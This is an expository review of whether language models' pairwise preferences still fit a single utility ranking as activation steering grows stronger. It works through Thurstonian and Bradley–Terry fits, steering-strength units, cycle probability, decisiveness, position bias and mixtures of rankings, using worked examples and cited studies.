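# Do language model preferences stay coherent as activation steering gets stronger?

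## Preferences, utility models and steering in language models

When a large language model is offered two options at a time, it picks some options more often than others, and in that sense it has preferences. Suppose a model prefers writing a story to solving an equation, and solving an equation to formatting a table. An experimenter then adds a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal state to make the table more attractive. With a small vector, the table may win a few more comparisons but still come last. With a larger one, it may overtake the equation, and later the story. A single ranking still describes the choices at each stage, even though the ranking changes. But the choices may also become incoherent. The table could beat the story while still losing to the equation, which loses to the story, so that no ranking fits. The model could also start answering at random, or reply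 "A" whatever the options are. Does a single ranking still describe the model's choices after the vector is added, and for how large a vector?

Activation steering means adding a vector in this way while the model runs, without changing its weights. The steering strength is the size of the added vector. No known study refits utilities at each of several steering strengths and counts the loops that appear. Existing experiments each measure part of this, such as choice rates at several strengths or fitted scores at a single strength, so an answer to the whole question has to be inferred by combining their results.

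### Asking a model what it prefers

Researchers usually measure a language model's preferences with forced choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) assembled 500 short descriptions of states of the world, from "You receive a kayak" to "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each of their prompts shows two descriptions as Option A and Option B, asks which state of the world the model would prefer, and tells it to reply with only "A" or "B". They found that larger models choose more consistently.

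A language model produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and software then draws one at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. In most of their experiments, Mazeika and colleagues gave the model each prompt ten times at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The share of replies in favour of an option estimates how often the model would choose it, and the variation between replies is choice noise. Five hundred descriptions make 124,750 pairs, and asking about all of them would take a lot of computation. An algorithm therefore starts with a random selection and keeps adding pairs that have few comparisons so far and whose two options look nearly equal, since those comparisons are the most informative.

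The order in which two options appear can affect which one a model chooses. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders, choosing whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. Counterbalancing means showing every pair in both orders, and averaging the two results gives a rate of 50 percent in the $3,000 case. Mazeika and colleagues interpret such replies as a model's way of expressing indifference, and they report that fitted utilities predict held-out comparisons markedly better after averaging. However, averaging would also improve prediction if answering "A" were merely a habit. The car example is more persuasive evidence of indifference, because GPT-4o stopped choosing by position when the sum was much higher or lower. If a steering vector made a model answer "A" to everything,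 averaging would give 50 percent on every pair, just as it would for random replies, and only separate counts for the two orders would show the difference.

Other experiments use different procedures. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, let the model choose which of two tasks to carry out. To fit utilities, they showed each pair in one random order, which balances position across the whole set but not within a pair. For steering, they ran every pair in both orders. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 about all 4,032 ordered pairs of 64 activities and compared the model's raw scores for the tokens "A" and "B" instead of sampling an answer. This gives each prompt one winner without sampling noise, but it counts a narrow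 win as much as a wide one.

### From choices to utilities

A utility is the number that a fitted model assigns to an option to explain how often the language model chooses it. In the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fit, each option's utility is a draw from a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ², and the option with the higher draw wins. If the draws are independent, the difference between two of them also follows a bell curve, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy². Option x wins when that difference is above zero, which gives

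P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. Take a gap of 1 between the means. With both variances at 0.5 the denominator is 1 and x wins 84 percent of the time. Raise both variances to 2 and the denominator doubles, and the rate drops to 69 percent. Whatever the variances, x wins more than half the time exactly when μx is greater than μy, so any set of rates that the formula reproduces has a single ranking behind it.

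Older models give every option the same variance. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, writes both classic versions as P(x over y) = F(μx − μy). If F is Φ, this is the fixed-variance Thurstone model. If F is the logistic function, so that P(x over y) = 1/(1 + e^−(μx − μy)), it is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. In this model, the difference in utility equals the log-odds of choosing x over y, ln(P(x over y)/P(y over x)). *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) describes the two models' estimates as nearly identical.

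Cattelan's running example shows how fitted utilities pool evidence across comparisons. Researchers asked 303 students in Vienna to compare six universities for a semester abroad. Students preferred London to Paris by 186 to 91, with 26 undecided. With Stockholm set to 0, the fitted utilities are 0.982 for London and 0.561 for Paris, so the predicted rate is Φ(0.421), or 66 percent, which matches the observed rate if the undecided students are split evenly. The fit is worse for St. Gallen and Barcelona. Students preferred St. Gallen by 144 to 134, yet Barcelona has the slightly higher utility (0.333 against 0.325), because each university's single utility is fitted to all five of its comparisons. Utilities fitted to a steered model involve the same kind of compromise, so one has to check the remaining errors to see how well they describe the model's choices.

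These formulas depend only on differences between utilities. Adding 5 to every μ changes no rate, so fitting the model requires a constraint, either that the utilities sum to zero or that one reference option has a utility of zero. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022) favour the sum-to-zero constraint in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*. The choice affects how a steering result looks. If steering raises one of three options by 3 units and leaves the others unchanged, utilities that must sum to zero will show a rise of 2 for that option and a misleading fall of 1 for each of the others. The utilities also have no natural zero. Cattelan points out that two people can give identical comparisons even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. Comparison data therefore would not show the effect of a vector that made every option more attractive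 by the same amount.

The unit of utility is as arbitrary as the zero, because multiplying every μ and every σ by ten leaves the fraction inside Φ unchanged. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, a manual for statistical software, explains that the coefficients of a choice model express effects relative to the standard deviation of whatever the model leaves unobserved. Suppose that the story, the equation and the table have utilities of 1, 0 and −1, and that the noise in each comparison has a standard deviation of 1. The story then beats the equation 84 percent of the time and the table 98 percent. If steering doubles the noise, these rates fall to 69 and 84 percent, and a program that holds the noise at 1 will report utilities of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Halving the utilities without changing the noise would have produced the same data.

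A shrinking utility scale and growing choice noise therefore produce the same fit. Fitting a separate variance for each option does not help, because it shows only which options are noisier than others, not the overall noise level. Gilg and colleagues note that a Thurstonian fit is identifiable only up to an affine transform (a shift and a rescaling), and they standardise utilities before comparing personas' profiles. The correlation between utilities before and after steering also ignores shift and scale, so it could be close to 1 even if every choice probability had moved most of the way to 50%.

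### How a steering vector is made

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses Llama 2-7B-Chat, which turns each token into a vector of 4,096 numbers and passes it through 32 layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, and the running total at a token's position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, this total determines the probabilities for the next token. Many features of text, such as sentiment, correspond roughly to directions in the space of these vectors, and activation steering relies on this.

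One way to compute a steering vector is to take a difference of means. Braun took questions such as whether the model would like 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, and appended the impatient answer to one copy of each question and the patient answer to another. Braun then ran both copies through the model and recorded the residual stream at the answer letter in layer 13. The vector for impatience is the average difference between the two recordings over 250 questions. Sofroniew and colleagues instead had the model write stories about characters who feel a given emotion, averaged the activations over those stories, and subtracted the average across all emotions.

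A second way to build a steering vector starts from utilities. Gilg and colleagues first fitted utilities to the model's choices among thousands of tasks. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream that predicts the utility of the task the model has just read. The probe has one weight for each of those numbers, so its weights can be used as a steering vector. This vector is linked directly to preference, whereas a vector for impatience or bliss affects choices only as far as the feature it represents does. However, steering with the probe's weights may not change the model's choices, because a direction can carry information about utility that later layers never use.

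Whatever its origin, the vector v enters by the same rule. At a chosen layer the experimenter replaces the residual stream h with

h + m·v,

where m is a multiplier, positive or negative, and all later layers compute from the altered total. Braun offers the hypothesis that a large shift takes activations outside the range on which the later layers trained, and that a vector entangled with other features changes those features as well. Both risks grow with m. If the hypothesis is right, one would expect orderly movement at small strengths and trouble at large ones, but it does not say where the change comes.

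### Units of strength

The multiplier m alone isn't enough to compare the strength of interventions across papers, because the size of the added vector is m times the length of v. Braun uses a multiplier of 1 by default, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) lists the most probable next tokens at 200, and Gilg and colleagues show results up to 0.06.

According to *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), researchers usually report steering strength as a raw coefficient, so the amount injected depends unpredictably on the vector's length and the model. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) gives all vectors at a layer the same length. This makes multipliers comparable within that layer, but not across layers or models, because the typical size of the residual stream changes with depth and architecture. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026)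 warns that the same coefficient can be negligible in one place and overwhelming in another.

A common fix is to state steering strength as a fraction of the residual stream's norm (its length). Gilg and colleagues and Sofroniew and colleagues both use the average norm at the layer, while *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* uses the norm of each token's activation. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that handles images as well as text, does not use the residual norm as its unit. In the layers it steers, residual norms range from about 244 to 391 and the steering vectors' norms from 33 to 59. A strength of 1 measured in residual norms is therefore about seven times a strength of 1 measured in steering-vector norms. *FearCaut-Qwen* argues that this difference is enough to produce degenerate text instead of a graded change.

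Steering strengths expressed in the same unit can still have different effects. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the force of a given coefficient scales with the layer's activation norm. In a model with two billion parameters, that norm was about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24, so the same coefficients had about 2.5 times the force at layer 24. The paper attributes a collapse in coherence at that layer to this difference. Sofroniew and colleagues steered at 0.5 of the average norm across several middle layers, while Gilg and colleagues used no more than 0.06 in a single layer for their main result. These strengths differ at least eightfold in nominally the same unit, but the studies also used different models, vectors and numbers of layers. It is safest to compare a strength only with others in the same experiment.

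### One option or the whole prompt

The experimenter also has to choose the tokens at which to add the vector. Steering the whole prompt adds the same vector to both options. If this raised both utilities equally, the preference between them would not change, so the vector can change preferences only if its effect depends on what the options contain. For example, a vector for impatience might raise the value of 10 dollars now more than that of 100 dollars next week. The vector is also added to the instructions and to the position where the model produces its letter, and there it may favour "A" or "B" directly. The method that Braun studies adds the vector at the positions after the user's prompt, which carries the same risk.

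Single-option steering adds the vector only at the tokens that describe one option. The steering stays with that option when the order changes, so counterbalancing can separate its effect from a preference for a particular letter label. This method can also test whether the vector only raises the option's utility. If it does, the same increase should explain the option's results against every opponent. Gilg and colleagues steer only one task's tokens in some runs. In others, they add the vector to one task's tokens and subtract it from the other's, which doubles the difference in steering between the tasks at the same stated strength.

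Sofroniew and colleagues split their 64 activities into halves, steered the tokens of one half, reran all the pairwise comparisons and recalculated each activity's Elo score, a chess-style rating based on a Bradley–Terry-type formula. A "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by 212 points on average, and a "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. If the average score across all activities stays constant, as it does under the usual chess updating rule, a 212-point rise in one half means an equal fall in the other. With the resulting 424-point gap, a steered activity would beat a formerly equal unsteered one about 92 percent of the time. These effects are large, but the study tested each vector at only one strength, and an average shift in Elo can hide uneven changes among the activities or choices that no longer fit any ranking.

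## How to tell moved utilities from noise, fixed answers and cycles

A preference cycle needs at least three options, so checking whether one ranking still fits a steered model's choices requires looking at how often it picks each option across several pairs together. Some of the measures researchers use for this give the same value whether steering has cleanly changed one preference or only made every choice noisier.

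### Transitivity when choices vary

Preferences are transitive if someone who always prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. A language model may choose x over y in some trials and y over x in others, so the condition has to be stated in terms of probabilities. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if a model chooses x over y at least half the time and y over z at least half the time, it also chooses x over z at least half the time. As Toyoda explains in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026), this amounts to a ranking of the options with possible ties. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models imply weak stochastic transitivity because they give each option a single score.

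Weak stochastic transitivity is a lenient condition. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) gives an example that satisfies it, in which x beats y 95 percent of the time, y beats z 95 percent of the time, and x beats z only 51 percent of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the rate at which x beats z to be at least as high as the larger of the other two rates, here 95 percent. Moderate stochastic transitivity lies between the two conditions and requires it to be at least as high as the smaller rate.

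Cattelan notes that the standard Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models satisfy strong transitivity. They do so because the gap in mean utility between x and z is the sum of the other two gaps, and a larger gap always means a higher rate. Strong transitivity can fail when options have separate variances, as in the model that Mazeika and colleagues fit. Let x and y have means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, and let z have a mean of −0.5 and a variance of 8.5. Then x beats y 84 percent of the time and y beats z 57 percent of the time, but x beats z only 69 percent of the time. The ranking is still x, y, z, but strong transitivity fails because 69 percent is below 84 percent. A theorem by He and Natenzon implies that moderate transitivity still holds for any Thurstonian model, whatever the variances.

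Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, measure how far the rate for x over z falls short of the strong condition, averaged over triples of options. They treat a large shortfall as evidence against any single noisy ranking, including the model of Mazeika and colleagues. But this argument assumes that every option has the same noise distribution, and Mazeika and colleagues' model allows the distributions to differ.

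People often violate strong transitivity too, for reasons that have little to do with incoherence. He and Natenzon describe a 1969 experiment in which Tversky and Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates picked it 85 percent of the time against the rectangle of similar shape, but 67 percent of the time against the one of different shape, because that comparison was harder. They split evenly between the two equal rectangles, so strong transitivity required 85 percent in both comparisons. A steered model that violates only the strong condition may likewise have trouble comparing particular pairs. If it violates the weak condition, no ranking fits its choices.

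Random utilities guarantee even weak transitivity only if their distributions have suitable shapes. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) gives the example of Efron's dice, four dice numbered so that each beats the next two-thirds of the time and the last beats the first two-thirds of the time. Utilities drawn independently from normal distributions cannot produce such a cycle, whatever their variances.

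Experimenters can only estimate how often a model prefers one option to another. If a model prefers x to y 64 percent of the time and answers ten times, y wins the majority in about 11 percent of such experiments and ties with x in about 17 percent. Noise alone can therefore produce apparent violations of transitivity, so a count of them needs a statistical test. As Toyoda points out, finding no significant violation means only that there is insufficient evidence against transitivity, not that the preferences are transitive.

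### Cycle probability, decisiveness and held-out accuracy

Cycle probability is the chance that one independent choice on each pair of three options forms a loop. A loop can run in either direction, so the formula has two terms:

P(x over y) · P(y over z) · P(z over x) + P(y over x) · P(z over y) · P(x over z).

Mazeika and colleagues estimate the rate of cycles by sampling triples of options. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) counts the cycles among a model's observed choices and divides by the number of triples.

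No Thurstonian model can give a triple a cycle probability above 0.25, the value that three coin flips give. Write the three rates around the loop as ½ + a, ½ + b and ½ + c, and the formula simplifies to ¼ + ab + bc + ca. Suppose that a and b are zero or positive, so that x is chosen over y at least half the time, and y over z. Moderate transitivity then requires c to be no higher than minus the smaller of a and b, so ab + bc + ca is at most zero. A cycle probability below 0.25 is harder to interpret, because ordinary choice noise also produces loops. An average over many triples can also hide a few bad ones. If one triple in ten has a cycle probability of 0.52 and the rest have 0.02, the average is only 0.07.

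Decisiveness measures how far the fitted choice probabilities, P, are from 0.5 on average, scaled to run from 0 to 1. *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) calls it μ-decisiveness and computes it as the mean of |2P − 1| over pairs of options. A model that always chooses the same winner in each pair scores close to 1. Wang and colleagues use the mean of |P − 0.5| instead, which is half as large.

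Held-out accuracy is how often the fitted utilities correctly predict comparisons that were not used to fit them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) set aside 5 percent of the pairs in each set of outcomes, between 459 and 701 pairs, and fit utilities on the rest. Mazeika and colleagues count a prediction as correct if the model chose the option with the higher utility more often. If predictions are instead scored against single replies, even perfect utilities will miss whenever the model happens to choose its less preferred option, so the best possible accuracy is (1 + decisiveness)/2. A fall in single-reply accuracy could therefore just mean that the replies had become noisier.

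### A clean move and added noise can look the same

If the story, the equation and the table again have means of 1, 0 and −1, and each has a variance of 1, the difference between two draws has a standard deviation of √2. The story then beats the equation with probability Φ(1/√2), or 0.76, and the equation beats the table at the same rate. The story beats the table with probability Φ(2/√2), or 0.92. These rates are lower than in the earlier example because there the noise in each comparison had a standard deviation of 1. The cycle probability is 0.76 × 0.76 × 0.08 + 0.24 × 0.24 × 0.92, about 0.10, and decisiveness is about 0.63. Utilities fitted to any two of the pairs predict the winner of the third, so held-out accuracy is 100 percent.

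If a steering vector raises the table's utility by 1.5 and does nothing else, the means become 1 for the story, 0.5 for the table and 0 for the equation. The story still beats the equation at a rate of 0.76. It beats the table at 0.64, and the table beats the equation at 0.64. Steering has moved the table past the equation and left a single ranking in place, yet the cycle probability has doubled to about 0.20 and decisiveness has dropped to 0.36.

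Suppose instead that the vector only doubles the standard deviation of the noise, which has the same effect on the rates as halving every gap. The fitted means for the story, the equation and the table are then 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The story beats the equation at a rate of 0.64, the equation beats the table at 0.64, and the story beats the table at 0.76. The clean move produced the same three rates, but for different pairs. Cycle probability and decisiveness don't depend on which option is which, so they are 0.20 and 0.36 in both cases. Held-out accuracy is also 100 percent in both.

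To tell a clean move from added noise, the experimenter has to compare the steered utilities with the unsteered ones. After the clean move, the new utilities correlate at 0.5 with the old ones, and the old utilities predict only two of the three winners. Added noise leaves the correlation at 1 and all three winners unchanged, but so does steering that has no effect, so identifying noise requires both an unchanged ranking and a higher cycle probability.

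Comparing the table's gains against each opponent, converted back into utility gaps, gives a sharper test. The clean move raises the table by 1.5 against both the story and the equation, while doubling the noise appears to raise it by 1 against the story and only 0.5 against the equation. Including an option that the table used to beat would make the difference clearer still, because a real rise in utility makes the table win that comparison more often, while added noise makes it win less often.

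If the experimenter steers the whole prompt, the rate of choosing the story over the equation also helps distinguish the clean move from added noise, because it stays at 0.76 after the clean move and falls to 0.64 with added noise. If the experimenter steers only the table option, the prompt comparing the story with the equation contains no vector, so its rate would stay the same whatever the vector did to the table.

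Nutter and colleagues measure decisiveness in models whose weights they have edited. They recognise that training may legitimately shift a model's preferences, and they use decisiveness to measure separately how consistent those preferences are. But in the example, a legitimate shift cuts decisiveness almost in half. Moving one option among the 500 they use would have a tiny effect, but a vector that lifted many low-ranked options into the middle of the ranking could have a large one, because they would have close contests with the options already there. Decisiveness can also rise for the wrong reason, if steering pushes options further apart in an arbitrary order.

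### A model that always picks the first option

Strong steering might make the model always choose whichever option comes first. Averaging over both orders then gives 0.5 for every pair, as it would for random replies, so decisiveness is 0 and the cycle probability is 0.25. Weak transitivity holds because all three options tie. Only the separate rates for each order distinguish this from random choice, since an option is chosen at a rate of 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, while random replies give about 0.5 in both orders.

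Without counterbalancing, if a model always picks the option in the same position, the result depends on how the experimenter orders the options. If the experimenter lists the story before the equation, and both before the table, the choices form a perfect ranking with no loops and 100 percent held-out accuracy. If the pairs are story–equation, equation–table and table–story, the choices form a loop. If the experimenter shows each pair once in a random order, two of the eight possible arrangements form loops, so about a quarter of all triples will appear cyclic.

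Position bias can be very strong even without steering. Wang and colleagues account for it by adding a constant to a Bradley–Terry model, so that the log-odds of choosing the first option equal the difference in utility plus the constant. On professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by odds of about 257 to 1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second by about 40 to 1. Such a constant would also reproduce GPT-4o's choices between money and a car, where position decided only the close comparison.

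Wang and colleagues remove position bias from their measure of preference strength but leave it in their cycle counts. They argue that intransitive choices are incoherent whether they come from position bias or from inconsistent utilities. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to know how a model will behave. For steering, it is worth separating the two causes, because showing the options in both orders can reveal preferences underneath a moderate position bias but does not remove a cycle caused by inconsistent utilities.

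Replies that contain no usable choice can disguise a breakdown in a similar way. Zhou and Ackerman give half a vote to each option when they cannot parse a reply. Gilg and colleagues report how often the model chose the steered task, counting only the replies in which it responded. Suppose a steered model produces gibberish 60 percent of the time and chooses the table in 90 percent of its other replies. The table's rate is 66 percent with half-votes, which looks like a mild preference, and 90 percent among valid replies, which looks like a strong one. A report of either figure should include the share of invalid replies.

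### A real cycle

If the story beats the equation, the equation beats the table and the table beats the story, each 80 percent of the time in both orders, then weak transitivity fails. The cycle probability is 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52, well above the limit of 0.25 for a Thurstonian model.

With all variances fixed at 1, the best-fitting utilities are three equal values, because each option wins one comparison and loses another by the same margin. The fitted rates are all 0.5 and decisiveness is 0, the same as for a model that always picks the first option. The steered model would look indifferent from the fitted utilities alone, even though it had a clear favourite in every pair.

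Letting the variances differ still does not let the model represent the cycle. The fit improves if one option, say the table, becomes extremely noisy. The model can then match the 80 percent rate for the story over the equation and put both of the table's comparisons near 50 percent. Decisiveness rises to about 0.2, but the fitted preferences still contain no cycle, and the algorithm could equally well have made the story or the equation the noisy option. Makhijani and Ugander prove more generally that no model with a concave log-likelihood (one where any local maximum is also the global maximum) can represent a cycle. They propose a model that scores each option on several dimensions, and the option that wins on most dimensions is preferred. With three dimensions, this model can reproduce any set of rates for three options.

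The loop shows up in held-out accuracy. If the experimenter fits fixed-variance utilities to the story–equation and equation–table pairs, they predict that the story will beat the table about 95 percent of the time, but it wins only 20 percent. The prediction is wrong whichever pair the experimenter leaves out, so held-out accuracy is zero, which is worse than guessing. With hundreds of options, a few loops among closely ranked ones would lower accuracy much less.

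Some loops arise from mixing several consistent rankings. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives an old example from voting theory. One-third of a population ranks A above B above C, one-third ranks B above C above A, and one-third ranks C above A above B. Each person is consistent, but the population prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. Chawla and colleagues suggest that language models likewise draw on a different internal ranking from one reply to the next. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tests language models against both weak transitivity and a mixture of rankings. An experimenter could also accidentally create such a loop by pooling replies from several prompts or steering strengths that each produce a different ranking.

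Mixtures can also produce only a limited amount of cycling. Any single ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so in any mixture the three rates add up to at most 2. This limits the cycle probability to one-third, which the voting example reaches. The rates in the 80 percent loop add up to 2.4, so no mixture of consistent rankings could produce that loop.

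### Which option carries the vector

Everything so far assumes that the steering treats each option the same way in every comparison. An experimenter who steers a different option in each pair can create a cycle. Gilg and colleagues add their vector to one task and subtract it from the other, and the model chooses the steered task about 1 percent of the time at the most negative strength and about 99 percent at the most positive. Suppose that the story, the equation and the table respond in the same way. Steering toward the story over the equation, the equation over the table and the table over the story would give a cycle probability of 0.97. Steering toward the story in both of its comparisons, and toward the equation over the table, would give an almost perfect ranking. Neither result would be evidence about the coherence of the model's preferences, because the experimenter determined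 it by choosing which option to steer toward in each pair.

Such data can't be used to test transitivity, even if "the story with the vector added" and "the story with the vector subtracted" are treated as separate options. The test needs three options that have all been compared with one another, but this design only compares options with the vector added to options with it subtracted. Among any three options, at least two have the same sign and so were never compared.

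The vector therefore has to be applied to the same option in every comparison, or to the whole prompt. Sofroniew and colleagues did this in their experiment on emotion vectors, steering the same half of the activities throughout. Gilg and colleagues' design instead measures how strongly a vector can push a single choice.

### Near-certain choices

Even with the right design, none of these measures can detect a vector that raises every option equally. Very successful steering also makes the size of a utility gap hard to estimate. With variances of 1, a choice rate of 95 percent corresponds to a utility gap of 2.3, and a rate of 99.9 percent to a gap of 4.4. Ten replies barely distinguish the two, since a model with a true rate of 95 percent gives ten identical answers about 60 percent of the time. If an option wins every comparison, its utility has no finite best value, because the fit keeps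 improving as the utility grows.

To avoid extreme estimates, Wang and colleagues penalise large utilities in their Bradley–Terry model. When they model how often a language model chooses the shorter of two tasks, they add a few artificial observations at the shortest and longest lengths, split evenly between wins and losses. These precautions are sensible, but the size of an extreme utility then depends partly on the penalty, so an apparent levelling-off at high steering strengths could come from the fitting method.

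The values below are for the worked example, with variances fixed at 1 and every pair shown in both orders. A loop changes transitivity and held-out accuracy. A fixed answer shows up clearly only in the difference between orders. Identifying added noise requires both the cycle probability and the correlation.

| Measure | No steering | Table raised by 1.5 | Noise doubled | Always picks first | Loop at 80% |
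|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak transitivity | holds | holds | holds | holds (all tied) | fails |
| Cycle probability | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Decisiveness | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Held-out accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | chance | 0% |
| Correlation with unsteered utilities | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | undefined | undefined |
| Difference in an option's rate between orders | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

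## How coherent preferences are before any steering

Cycles in a steered model's choices may have been present before steering. To judge what steering does, we need to know how well a single ranking describes the same model's choices without it. In published results, the fit ranges from almost perfect to rather poor, partly because the tests use different standards.

### Fewer cycles in larger models

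The most optimistic results come from Mazeika and colleagues, who tested 23 models on their forced choices, 18 with public weights and five proprietary, all released by the end of 2024. They found that larger models are more decisive and that the fitted utilities predict more of their held-out comparisons. The probability of a preference cycle falls steeply as a model's score rises on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and is below 1 percent for the largest models.

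A model that always made the same choice within each pair, but chose arbitrarily across pairs, would produce far more cycles than that. The low rate also means that the choices can't be very noisy. For three evenly spaced options with equal noise, a cycle probability of 1 percent means that the model picks each option over the one ranked just below it about 91 percent of the time.

The trend with model size is harder to interpret because random variation in a model's choices also produces loops. Small models may have a ranking that this variation obscures, or they may have no ranking.

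The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also remained highly correlated when Mazeika and colleagues made superficial changes to the prompt. The researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the question, replaced "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and placed the question after long passages of software engineering text. The utilities changed far more when the researchers prompted a model to answer as a particular politician. The correlation was 0.98 between simulated versions of Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but 0.13 between Sanders and Donald Trump. As a rough scale for steering, a vector that lowered the correlation with the unsteered utilities to 0.13 would have changed the preferences about as much as replacing Sanders with Trump in the prompt.

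### How much answer order matters

Critics of these results objected that, for some pairs, the order of the options affects the answer more than the options themselves do. The fitted utilities might then describe weak preferences combined with a strong habit of choosing by position. Mazeika and colleagues reply that they average over both orders, and that order effects become rare in larger models. The remaining effects occur mostly in close comparisons, where a given model usually leans towards the same letter, "A" for GPT-4o and "B" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This fits their view that a model expresses indifference by always choosing the same letter.

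Wang and colleagues provide some evidence against that view. They tested 20 models from ten providers, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each model had to start on the task it chose. One set of options had 200 questions, mostly from Quora, and the other had 180 professional tasks from the GDPval benchmark. Mistral Large favoured the second option by about 4 to 1 on the questions and the first by about 62 to 1 on the professional tasks. If a model used a fixed letter to signal indifference, one would expect it to use the same letter in both settings. Wang and colleagues suggest that longer task descriptions may strengthen the effect of position. They also found much smaller position biases in models that reason before answering.

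Averaging over both orders preserves the ranking if position adds a constant to the log-odds, as in the model that Wang and colleagues fit. The option with the higher utility still wins more than half the time on average, however large the constant is, but the choice rates move towards 50 percent. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first question by about 16 to 1. With that bias, an option that would otherwise win 90 percent of the time wins 99 percent of the time when it comes first and 36 percent when it comes second, for an average of 68 percent. A steering vector that changed only the position bias would therefore change decisiveness and cycle probability without changing any utility.

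Position bias also complicates the link between capability and coherence. Wang and colleagues compared the logarithm of cycle probability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. On the questions, more capable models tended to have fewer cycles (correlation −0.67). Six other measures of capability gave correlations between −0.64 and −0.82. Without the six models that favoured one position by more than about 3 to 1, the correlation was −0.60. The corresponding rank correlation was −0.43, which is not statistically significant with the 14 remaining models.

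On the professional tasks, removing the seven most biased models left a correlation of only −0.25. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that weak models with strong position biases may have inflated the trend there. With 13 models remaining, a correlation of −0.25 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.70 to 0.35, so the filtered data are too few to show whether the trend exists.

### Testing for a single ranking

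Even a model with few cycles can violate strong stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues looked for such violations in seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Each model compared every pair among 50 items on each of four tasks. Two tasks ask for judgments about which of two jokes is funnier and which of two pedestrians a driverless car should sacrifice. The pedestrians come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that put such dilemmas to the public. The other two tasks ask factual questions: which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The researchers used four versions of each prompt, showed every pair in both orders and labelled the items with random letters.

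To measure violations, they first rank the 50 items by average win rate. For each triple i, j, k in that order, the shortfall is

max(max(P(i over j), P(j over k)) − P(i over k), 0),

and the mean over all triples is the strong-transitivity deficit. To estimate how much deficit sampling noise alone would produce under one ranking, Chawla and colleagues assume that the chance of one item beating another depends only on the gap between their average win rates. The curve linking the gap to the chance can have any shape as long as it never falls. They fit this curve to the data, use it to simulate 1,000 data sets with the same number of comparisons per pair, and check how often the simulated deficit is as large as the observed one.

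For nearly every combination of model and task, the observed deficit was significantly above the simulated one. It was still significantly above when the test was repeated separately for each wording and order to rule out the mixing of prompts as the cause. The median excess ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092, or about 9 percentage points per triple, for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine.

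### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues attribute the violations to a mixture of consistent rankings. In their formula, the model uses ranking k for a given reply with probability πk. It then either flips a coin, with probability αk, or follows that ranking's own Bradley–Terry scores θ:

P(i over j) = Σk πk [αk/2 + (1 − αk) F(θik − θjk)],

where F is the logistic function. They summarise the result as an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight and 2 if two rankings share it equally. Their estimates are below, with an asterisk where the fitting procedure did not converge well.

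| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

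Some rankings are easy to interpret. The method finds a main ranking in human answers on the Moral Machine, with 59 percent of the weight, that prioritizes protecting children and pregnant women. Another, with 26 percent, places doctors and executives above children and pregnant women. Gemma 4 31B has only one ranking, and it resembles the main human one.

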